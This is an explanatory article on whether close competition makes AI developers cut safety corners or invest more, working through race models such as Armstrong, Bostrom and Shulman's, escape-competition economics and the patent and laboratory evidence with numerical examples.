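# Does Close Competition Make AI Developers Cut Safety Corners or Invest More?

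## What close competition means and why theory gives two answers

Competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI) is close when the gap between the leading companies is small, measured in capability or in months. Each developer must divide its time, money and computing power between getting ahead and making its system less likely to cause harm. Its safety effort is the amount it puts into making the system safer. Economic theory supports two predictions about how closely matched developers divide these resources. One is that each skimps on safety to get in front. The other is that they invest more than a firm with a comfortable lead or a hopeless deficit would, and some of the extra investment can go to safety.

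### One month of testing

Suppose Developer A is a month ahead of Developer B. Each has a system almost ready for release, and can either release it immediately or spend another month testing it for dangerous faults. If both test, or neither does, A stays a month ahead. If only A tests, B catches up. If only B tests, A's lead grows to two months.

Put the value of the whole market at 100 points. Level developers split it evenly, and each month of lead moves 10 points from the developer behind to the one in front. An untested system costs its own developer 6 points on average in lawsuits, repairs and lost reputation. It costs the rival another 6, because a scandal hurts the whole industry. The four possible outcomes are then:

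| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 60, B 40 | A 44, B 44 |
| A releases at once | A 64, B 24 | A 48, B 28 |

Whatever B does, A gains 4 points by releasing at once instead of testing, and the same is true for B. Neither testing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet both would do better if both tested. A would have 60 points instead of 48, and B would have 40 instead of 28. The gap between them is 20 points either way.

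In a race to the bottom, each rival lowers its safety effort because the others do, until all are worse off. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this could happen among AI companies. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut too. In this account, the cuts could continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

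The 10 points that go with each month are a first-mover advantage, the extra gain from arriving before rivals. Askell and colleagues trace this advantage to patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They also acknowledge that it may be weak or absent in AI. A company that arrives later can build on the leader's research, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will permit. If arriving first is worth little, companies have little reason to rush, and a race to the bottom becomes less likely.

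The 6 points that fall on the rival are an externality. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses the term for a decision's large effects on people not directly involved in the transaction. Harm to the public is also an externality, but the table leaves it out because neither developer bears it. Li Gan applies the idea to AI in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

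A race can damage safety even without externalities of this sort, though they make the race worse and may be most of what matters for the public. Some people hold that externalities are the entire problem, because if an unsafe system could harm only its maker and its maker's customers, competition would supply roughly the safety that customers wanted. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, disagrees. He argues that in a race, whatever improves one side's chance of winning reduces the other's, so rivals spend too much on winning even when each bears all of its own risk. In the example, without the 6 points that fall on the rival, each developer still gains 4 by releasing at once. They end with 54 and 34, instead of the 60 and 40 they would have had if both had tested.

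### Competitive pressure as a slope

In the example, a developer rushes if a month is worth more than the 6 points it loses by releasing without testing, and otherwise tests. The table sets the value of a month at 10 whatever the lead, but in real contests the value probably depends on the lead. If A were a year ahead and already had nearly all the market, it might lose only one point by delaying a month, and it would test out of self-interest alone. B, a year behind, would gain only about one point by hurrying, so it would test too.

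Dafoe defines the competitive pressure on a developer as the rate at which its chance of winning rises with its own investment in winning, while its rival's investment stays fixed. If P(x, y) is the developer's chance of winning when it invests x and its rival invests y, the pressure is ∂P/∂x. The pressure is low for a developer far ahead, since an extra million dollars might lift its chance only from 98 percent to 98.1 percent. It is also low for one far behind. Between level rivals, the pressure is high, since the same million might lift a developer's chance from 50 percent to 60 percent.

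That last case requires that investment improve performance and that performance decide who wins. Dafoe points out that in a lottery the slope is flat, however level the players are. A small gap therefore creates strong pressure only where decisiveness is high, meaning that a small advantage in performance is fairly sure to win the race. Two developers a week apart may be under little pressure if their customers choose by habit, or by which product came bundled with their office software.

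The definition also assumes that somebody wins. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no finish line. "Winning" would then mean something like holding the lead for the next few months. They still expect companies to have more reason to speed up when the gap is small, and the leader to have less reason to trade safety for speed as the gap widens. A company might also decide that the best position is just behind the leader, in which case the prospect of drawing level would give it no reason to rush.

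### Three things called competition

"Competition" can mean the number of rivals, the size of the gap between them, or how little profit rivals earn when they are level, which is called the intensity of competition. Each can change without the others. If one of ten developers is two years ahead of the rest, the field is crowded but the competition is not close. Two developers a week apart whose customers cannot easily switch are in close competition, but it is not intense because both earn a comfortable profit. If those customers could switch overnight and drove prices down to cost, competition would become intense, even though the number of developers and the gap between them had not changed.

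A finding about one of these quantities may not apply to the others, and their effects can be opposite. In *Innovation and Competitive Pressure* (2008), the economist Xavier Vives studied what firms spend on lowering their production costs. Adding firms tends to reduce what each one spends. Making their products closer substitutes increases it, provided that average demand for each product does not shrink. People would ordinarily call either change "more competition". Gan finds that adding AI companies makes each one race harder, assuming that the industry's total danger at a given research effort does not depend on the number of companies. This result concerns the number of companies and does not show what happens when two of them draw level.

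The distinction matters most for the second prediction, because the research behind it varies the intensity of competition. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models every industry as having exactly two firms, so the number of rivals never changes. Competition is more intense when two technologically level firms each keep a smaller share of the profit a leader would make, ranging from half down to nothing. The technological gap is a separate variable, and more intense competition widens it on average. Level firms work harder to break away, while a laggard has less to gain from catching up, because profits are low when the firms are level. Intensely competitive industries therefore spend less time neck and neck, so reading "competition" in such a study as "a small gap" may get the relationship backwards.

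Schmutzler's *The relation between competition and innovation* shows that more competition can plausibly raise or lower research spending, even when competition is defined quite narrowly. It is more likely to raise spending by leaders than by laggards, and less likely to raise any firm's spending when research spills over strongly to rivals. An industry-wide average can hide opposite responses by leaders and laggards.

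### The two predictions

The first prediction is that closely matched developers shift effort from safety to speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the basic mechanism, in which a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats racing as a risk in its own right because developers who race for advantage are more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Both passages concern rivalry in general, not close rivalry in particular. Askell and colleagues note that how much racing reduces safety spending depends partly on how close the race is. The best-known argument about the gap itself is a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the leader is safer the further ahead it is.

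The second prediction is that closely matched rivals invest more, because they earn little while they are level and can earn more by pulling ahead. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. Aghion and colleagues use it to explain the rising side of an inverted U, in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition intensifies. However, they counted patents, which don't measure safety. The effect applies to safety only if being safer helps a firm pull ahead.

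Customers sometimes reward safety. According to Askell and colleagues, this happens only if companies know how safe their products are, customers can find out, and customers care enough to pay more or go elsewhere. In the example, suppose a tested system takes 8 points of the market from an untested one. A developer that releases immediately still gains 10 points from being earlier, but it now loses 8 in customers and 6 in costs it bears itself, so both developers test. The competition is exactly as close as before, but customers now reward testing more.

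Several features of AI make those conditions hard to meet. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, and waiting for failures is a poor way to learn about them when they are irreversible. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make those companies pay for more of their failures.

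One of the more optimistic experts in the *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* survey expects developers to cooperate to avoid an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the US in 1979, because they fear the public and regulatory backlash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that rivalry may lead to earlier deployment and less evaluation, but that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

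Both predictions can come true together. Suppose a developer spends 100 million dollars a year, including 20 million on safety. When a rival draws level, the developer raises its budget to 150 million but lets the safety share fall from 20% to 10%. Total investment rises by half, while safety spending drops to 15 million. Dafoe expects roughly this pattern. As pressure rises, some contestants drop out, and those who stay put more into winning and less into anything else they value. Evidence that level rivals spend heavily on research therefore doesn't show whether they spend more or less on safety.

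Dafoe goes further and suggests using the word "safety" only for safety effort that does not help a developer win. This isolates the part that a race threatens, but it also makes the first prediction true almost by definition, because effort that customers reward no longer counts. Testing the predictions against each other requires counting all safety effort, including effort that customers reward.

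### Signs of corner-cutting

Outsiders seldom see a safety budget, so evidence has to come from conduct. For Askell and colleagues, responsible development includes testing a system while building it, evaluating its effects on society before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. Those practices leave traces, and so do the failures that follow when a developer neglects them. Five are useful:

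- Time spent testing: how long a developer examines a system before release, and whether it ever postpones one because of what it found.
- Quality of tests: whether the testers look for the serious dangers, have enough access to find them, and can stop a release with a bad result.
- Disclosure: whether the developer publishes what it tested and what went wrong, and whether it does so by the day of release.
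- Defects: the faults and accidents that appear once people use the system, relative to how much they use it.
- Speed of repair: the time from the discovery of a fault to a working correction in users' hands.

Any of these measures can mislead on its own. Testing time may shrink because automated tests run faster, and the number of known defects may rise because more people are looking for them. A long safety document can describe weak tests. Quick repair is good, but a company that counts on it may release earlier and more carelessly, and repairs cannot undo irreversible harm.

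How a sign changes with the gap between developers also matters more here than its level. If testing gets shorter and faults increase as a rival closes in, and both trends reverse when the lead grows again, that supports the first prediction. Longer or better testing as a rival closes in supports the second. A developer that tests poorly whether its nearest rival is a week or a year behind is cutting corners for some other reason.

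## A model in which the leader's safety rises with its lead

Unlike the testing example, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) does not give a month of lead a fixed value. The size of the lead determines how much a rival can gain by cutting corners, and therefore how careful the leader can be without being overtaken. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models of technology races build on it.

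In this model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The race ends there, so the other teams' safety levels don't directly affect whether a disaster happens.

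A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. When e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Because safety is subtracted from the score, moving from no precautions to complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. A team that drops every precaution can make up the largest possible gap in capability if μ is 1, but only a quarter of that gap if μ is 4. The subtraction also means that safety can only slow a team down, so the model covers safety only in Dafoe's narrow sense.

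### The leader's safety when everyone knows the gap

Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by D, and everyone knows it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − D. Its system would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). The second team gains nothing by undercutting when

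s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of D/e, because the second team would undercut it if it were any safer. If D is at least as large as e, the leader chooses complete safety.

At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with a level of almost 0.3, and would prefer that to losing, which gives it nothing. A lead of 0.6 reduces the risk to 40%, and a lead of 1 removes it. When enmity is lower, the same lead allows more safety. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

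The second team never wins in this version, but the leader takes fewer precautions because the second team is willing to cut corners. If the two are exactly level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain, even if enmity is only 0.01. That is hard to believe of real developers. At that enmity, though, a lead of 0.01 would make the leader completely safe.

To find the average risk over many races, Armstrong and colleagues weight each possible lead by how likely it is. The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is no larger than e, average safety is just that gap divided by e, so the average risk is

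1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is one third and the average risk is 67%. When μ is larger than e, some leads are larger than the leader needs to avoid all risk, and the excess doesn't make it any safer. The formula then has an extra term, (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n). With e = 0.5 and everything else the same, the average risk is 42%. In a quarter of those races, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead and takes no risk.

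Adding teams raises the risk because it shrinks the leader's average lead. Going from two teams to five cuts that lead from one third to one sixth and raises the risk at e = 1 from 67% to 83%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests another method, in which every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Losing is then less bad, because the winner keeps less. Suppose every developer pledges half, and regards that money going to good causes as 20% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56, and a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2. However, the promise has to be credible, and a company that made such a profit might be powerful enough to avoid paying.

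### How information changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety and each wins with probability 1/n. Consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. It also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

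s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses the safety level s = x/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1, again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risk than strong ones. The average risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is less than k, and k^n/((n + 1)μ^n) otherwise.

For two teams, the average risks are:

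| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when developers know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Comparing the last two columns is more useful, since real developers usually know something about their own capability. When capability varies widely, the risk more than doubles if developers know their rival's capability as well as their own.

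Suppose two teams have capabilities of 3.9 and 3.8, where μ = 4 and e = 1. If each knows only its own capability, both assume that the other is probably well behind, and both choose complete safety. Once they learn that they are 0.1 apart, the leader's safety drops to 0.1 and the risk rises from zero to 90%. Information can also lower the risk. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses safety of 0.75, while a leader that knows it is 1.2 ahead chooses complete safety.

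Which effect matters more depends on how often each situation arises. A team that cannot see its rivals' capabilities takes risks only if its own capability is low, so a dangerous winner appears only when every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks as 1/μ^n. When all teams can see each other's capabilities, a dangerous winner can appear whenever the top two are close, and the chance of that shrinks only as 1/μ. At low values of μ and e, however, full information can be safer, as in the second row of the table.

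The same reasoning explains the one case where extra teams reduce the danger. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and e = 0.5. At μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At μ = 6, it lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are much less likely than two to all be weak. If the teams also knew each other's capabilities, the same increase at μ = 6 would raise the risk from 8% to 19%.

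### When the better team can lose

In all of this the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a probability. They model two states racing for a powerful military technology, where a state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)).

Here m is decisiveness. A state with a score lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

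Uncertainty removes the strange result that level rivals always abandon every precaution. If one of two level states cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, which is worth mεse/4 to it. The extra risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, so the two effects balance at s = 2/(me), again up to a maximum of 1. Level rivals therefore take full precautions unless decisiveness (m) times enmity (e) exceeds 2, which means a close race is dangerous when a small advantage is likely to settle it and losing would be bad for the loser. At e = 0.9, level rivals choose full safety when m = 2, but only 0.37 when m = 6 and 0.11 when m = 20.

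A lead still makes the front-runner safer in this model, but the laggard behaves differently. At e = 1 and m = 6, two evenly matched states each choose a safety level of 0.33, and the risk of disaster is 67%. If one pulls ahead by about 1.07 in capability, it chooses complete safety, while the laggard drops to 0.20. Disaster is then possible only if the laggard wins, which happens in one race in six, so the overall risk falls to about 13%.

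The effect of information also depends on how decisive the race is. In simulations with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting both states see each other's capability is more dangerous than letting each see only its own when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. As luck starts to matter more, states that know they are close gain less by dropping precautions, so both quickly become more careful. A state that knows only that it is weak has less reason to change. The warning against too much information therefore applies to decisive races. It is still at least as safe for states to know neither capability as to know only their own.

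Their historical examples fit this pattern, but they were chosen to illustrate the model, and most show haste more clearly than carelessness. Early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. At that stage it was uncertain how much advantage extra effort would bring, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission. As the estimates narrowed, the American programme became better funded and more secretive, and it went ahead with its first test although some of its physicists feared igniting the atmosphere. In the late 1950s the US could not see how far the Soviet Union had got with long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed it was far ahead. The US therefore hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4.

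The assumption that only the winner's safety counts also matters a good deal for AI, where several companies release systems and the one in second place doesn't stop. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If both contribute equally to overall safety, neither knows its capability, and e = 0.9, each chooses 45% less safety than when only the winner counts, unless its safety was already capped at the maximum of 1. The risk also rises in their simulations of states that can see each other.

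### A laggard that gambles

In these models each side chooses once, but a real developer can wait, learn more about its technology and release it later. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. They find that closing the gap can raise or lower the shared risk. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so the risk rises as the race becomes level. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners while still behind, and the risk falls when it draws level.

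Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits. It could deploy now, with probability w of winning and probability d of causing a disaster. Count a disaster as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e. Waiting costs e, while deploying costs d + (1 − d − w)e. Deploying is better when

e > d/(d + w).

If the laggard's chance of winning (w) is 40% and the chance of disaster (d) is 10%, it deploys when enmity (e) is above 0.2. If catching up teaches it enough to cut the chance of disaster to 2%, with the same chance of winning, it deploys when enmity is above about 0.05. At e = 0.1, catching up therefore raises the risk it takes from zero to 2%, because it would not have deployed while behind. At e = 0.8, it would have deployed anyway, so catching up lowers the risk from 10% to 2%. A weaker laggard with only a 5% chance of winning needs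 enmity above 0.67 before deploying at the original 10% risk is worthwhile. These calculations leave out the leader, which may also hurry.

As the gap between bitter rivals closes, risk can start low while the laggard has no hope, rise when a gamble becomes worthwhile, and fall again when the laggard understands the technology well enough to compete without gambling. Risk does not fall this way in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because teams never learn how to get the same performance more safely. Experiments can test whether real people take bigger risks when they are behind.

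Stafford and colleagues also find that making the riskiest technologies safer can reduce risk less than expected, or even increase it, if rivals were not yet deploying them. In the arithmetic above, a laggard with e = 0.18 does not deploy when the chance of disaster is 10%. If engineers reduce that chance to 8%, it deploys, and the actual risk rises from zero to 8%.

### A front-runner deciding whether to pause

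A government may have to choose whether to race at all, rather than how much to invest in safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work, or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses causes no catastrophe but may lose the race.

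One state, the front-runner, leads in capability by Δ. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where σ is technological uncertainty. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 if a state loses nothing by coming second to 1 if the winner takes everything. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured relative to the value of a safe win. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster at worst destroys everything the winner could gain. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, since human extinction could be far worse for a state than winning is good.

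A state compares its payoff from pausing with its payoff from racing, given what the other does. For example, if the laggard pauses, the front-runner also prefers to pause when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (its chance of losing) − 1.

A longer lead lowers the chance of losing, so a smaller fear of catastrophe is enough to make the front-runner pause. For the laggard, the same condition gets harder to meet as the gap grows. Calculating all four such conditions with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 gives these stable outcomes:

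| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Level states | Front-runner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause, or both race | Front-runner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |

When C is 2, evenly matched states can keep a pause going if they trust each other. If one has a lead of 0.2, the pause breaks down because the laggard sees a chance to overtake a front-runner that has stopped. The laggard wins 38% of the time, which makes the overall risk of catastrophe about 6%, compared with zero if both pause and 15% if both race. When C is 5, the same lead helps because the front-runner pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard then prefers to pause too, so neither has to rely on trust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a related pattern between firms. In one equilibrium, the leader pauses until safety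 or its rival catches up, while the follower races.

Evenly matched states remain the hardest to restrain when the fear of catastrophe is modest. Roussel and colleagues call this preemption, because each state races for fear that the other will reach superintelligence first. Reducing the winner's gain, W, makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a pause once C reaches about 0.8, instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas. σ therefore measures how much luck decides the winner, which is the inverse of decisiveness.

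The model shows when the gap between rivals makes a state willing to stop racing altogether, a result that depends heavily on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. It can't show a developer cutting a week of testing when a competitor catches up, because the 15% risk is the same for any state that races, however close its rival.

### The gap and the chance of a deal

If a close race is dangerous and a gap tempts the laggard to gamble, the two sides may do better by making a deal. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models one in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they are not using it to build weapons.

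When the rewards of being first are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to offer help, because the laggard is no threat. A laggard that is nearly level has a good chance of winning, which it may not give up for any help the leader would be willing to offer. When the gap is moderate, the leader has reason to offer help and the laggard has reason to accept it in exchange for not racing.

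Sharing knowledge also has an advantage over paying the laggard to stay out. A leader that promises yearly payments could stop once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard capable enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. According to Stafford and Trager, a knowledge-sharing deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

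A mutual pause depends more on monitoring, because each side needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that time with illustrative numbers. One follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, that knowledge runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Another follower also starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader. It needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

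In Gan's example, the agreement benefits both sides only while the leader has at least 6.89 months to respond to cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which shortens the time a cheating follower would need. After 18.9 months, the leader's response time falls to the 6.89-month minimum. If the two countries start with equal capability, a cheater has no gap to close first, so an agreement can hold only if the cheater's lead would have to reach at least 6.89 months before it became decisive.

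## The escape-competition effect: when level rivals invest more

In a race where safety can only slow a developer down, developers become careless when they draw level. The second prediction, that level rivals invest more, comes from research that leaves safety out and studies how much firms spend to get ahead of each other. Aghion and colleagues use a model of step-by-step innovation, in which a firm that has fallen behind must catch up with its rival before overtaking it.

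### Two firms, at most one step apart

Each industry in the model contains two firms making the same product. An innovation cuts a firm's unit cost by a fixed proportion. An industry is level when both firms have the same cost, and unlevel when one firm, the leader, is an innovation ahead of the other, the laggard. The leader can never get two steps ahead, because the laggard copies the leader's old technology as soon as the leader improves on it. A leader therefore gains nothing from more research and does none. Assuming immediate copying keeps the mathematics simple, but the model can't show how hard a real leader would work to extend its lead.

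Customers spend 1 unit of money per period in each industry. If an innovation halves costs, the leader can charge the laggard's cost and keep half the revenue as profit, so its profit, π, is 0.5. The laggard earns nothing. The intensity of competition, c, is 1 minus the share of π that each level firm earns. It ranges from 0.5, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they undercut each other until price equals cost.

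Each firm chooses an innovation rate, n, which is the number of steps it can expect to make per period, and pays n²/2 for it. It raises n until a little more speed costs as much as it is worth, which happens when n equals the value of moving up one step. A laggard also catches up by copying, at a rate h that costs it nothing. If firms value future profit as highly as present profit, the rate of a level firm, L, is

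L = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

and the rate of a laggard, F, is

F = √(h² + L² + 2π) − h − L.

Suppose there is no free copying (h = 0) and the leader's profit is 0.5. The level firm's rate is then √c. Raising c, the intensity of competition, from 0.5 to 1 lifts that rate from 0.71 to 1.00 and cuts the laggard's from 0.52 to 0.41. Each level firm doubles its research spending, from 0.25 to 0.5 per period, even though its profit falls from 0.25 to zero. It spends more because the gap between its current profit and the leader's has doubled. The laggard's rate falls because catching up would only make it level, which is worth less than before.

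In this model, a level firm invests more than a laggard at every intensity of competition, and the leader invests nothing. This is the clearest form of the second prediction, but the model covers a gap of only one step, so it can't show what a firm would do if it were hopelessly far behind.

How much level rivals invest also depends on why they are level. With a free copying rate of 0.3, a level firm under the most intense competition innovates at a rate of 0.74 instead of 1.00. Easy copying keeps rivals close, but it also shortens any lead, so they spend less on trying to win one. Two developers that are close because they quickly learn each other's methods have less reason to invest than two that reached the same point independently.

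### How the mix of industries produces an inverted U

An industry stops being level when either firm innovates, and becomes level again when the laggard catches up. In the long run these movements balance, so the share of industries with a leader is 2L/(2L + F + h). More intense competition raises this share.

Without free copying, total innovation falls steadily as competition intensifies, from 0.76 steps per industry to 0.69. Level firms speed up, but industries spend so much of their time unlevel that the slower laggards outweigh them. Free copying makes level industries more common, which gives the escape-competition effect more weight. With h = 0.3 and π = 0.5, the results are:

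| Intensity of competition (c) | Level firm's rate | Laggard's rate, without copying | Industries with a leader | Total innovation, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, total innovation rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. At this level of profit, this pattern appears only if the copying rate is between about 0.14 and 0.47. Competition always reduces total innovation when the rate is lower and always increases it when the rate is higher.

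The hump in the table is also very shallow. Total innovation never changes by more than 3%, while the level firm's rate rises by 59%. The inverted U describes an average over level and unlevel industries, which can stay almost flat even when closely matched rivals change their behaviour a lot. Whether a study finds an inverted U is therefore not enough to show whether level rivals invest more.

### Patents and profit margins

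Aghion and colleagues looked for the inverted U among 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They sorted the firms into 17 industries, giving 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per firm, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin. After they allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes affecting all industries in a given year, patenting peaked at a margin of about 5%, close to that of the median industry.

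Innovation can change profit margins as well as respond to them. To separate the two effects, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that altered competition for reasons other than innovation, including the Thatcher government's privatisations and the creation of the European single market. The curve kept its shape, both in this test and when they replaced patents with research spending, which is closer to what the second prediction is about. But British firms did not have to report research spending before 1990, so the sample for that result was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

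One of their tests used the productivity gap between firms. In industries where the gap was smaller, firms patented more at any given level of competition, and the inverted U was steeper. This supports the model, but the measure is crude because it compares the average firm with the most productive one. In the median industry, the average firm was about half as productive as the best. An industry only slightly more even than that would count as closely matched, though its top two firms might be far apart.

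One later reanalysis supports the shape of the curve. Aghion and colleagues used a quadratic curve, which can't level off without eventually turning down. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, Gelman (2025) replaced it with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, which can level off if that fits the data better. Assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry, he found a probability of more than 99% that patenting first rises with competition and then falls. That is a strong assumption for industries as different as furniture and telephones. In a longer account of the work, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), Gelman also doubts that patent counts measure innovation well or that profit margins measure competition. He was puzzled, for example, that the furniture industry had so many patents.

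American data give a less consistent picture. In *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, Hashmi (2013) studied listed US manufacturing firms and found that patenting fell slightly as competition increased. To isolate the effect of competition, he used changes in exchange rates, which expose some industries to more foreign competition than others. In a 2011 version of the paper, he had used different measures of foreign competition and found that patenting rose with competition. That version covered 7,789 firms in 116 industries between 1976 and 2001, and Hashmi reported that the result held in many alternative tests.

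Hashmi's result changed direction between the two versions of his paper, and so did his explanation. In 2011 he explained the difference between the two countries by assuming that US firms are more closely matched than British ones, and in the published version he assumed the opposite. He found some support in the data for each assumption, although he called it weak in 2011, and in the published version he added that differences in data and samples might explain the contrast between the countries. Neither result gives much support to a theory that can explain either one by reversing an assumption about the gap between firms. *Competition & Innovation: Evidence from U.S. Patent and Productivity Data* (2014) found no sign in more than two decades of US manufacturing data that competition holds innovation back.

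### Testing the effect in a laboratory

An experimenter can change the profits of level firms directly, without relying on patents or margins. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) ran two laboratory experiments in which participants acted as firms and could pay for research that might move their technology up one step. The experimenters intensified competition by reducing what firms earned while their technologies were level.

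More intense competition made level firms invest significantly more in research and made firms that were behind invest less. Both responses match the model. The experimenters set the profits, so innovation could not have caused the change in competition, though it might have in the patent data.

This is the best evidence that the escape-competition effect is real, but it comes from a game that rewards only technological steps. Participants had no reason to make their technology safer and no way to harm anyone by being careless. The experiment also varied the intensity of competition rather than the size of the gap between rivals, so it doesn't show how a firm's investment changes as a rival closes a long gap month by month.

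### Where the extra effort goes

A step in the model is anything that lowers a firm's cost of making a product. Both finding a cheaper way to detect faults and discovering that customers don't notice when the firm stops looking for them would count. Level rivals put more effort into whatever wins sales, which may or may not include safety.

Even when safety work wins some sales, a firm may shift hours from it to other work. Suppose a firm has a fixed number of research hours. An hour of work on the product is worth g, the value of pulling ahead. The first hour of safety work saves the firm 10 points in accident costs, the second saves 5, and hour s saves 10/s. The firm moves hours to safety until 10/s = g. If more intense competition raises g from 0.71 to 1.00, as in the case without copying, the firm cuts its safety work from about 14 hours to 10.

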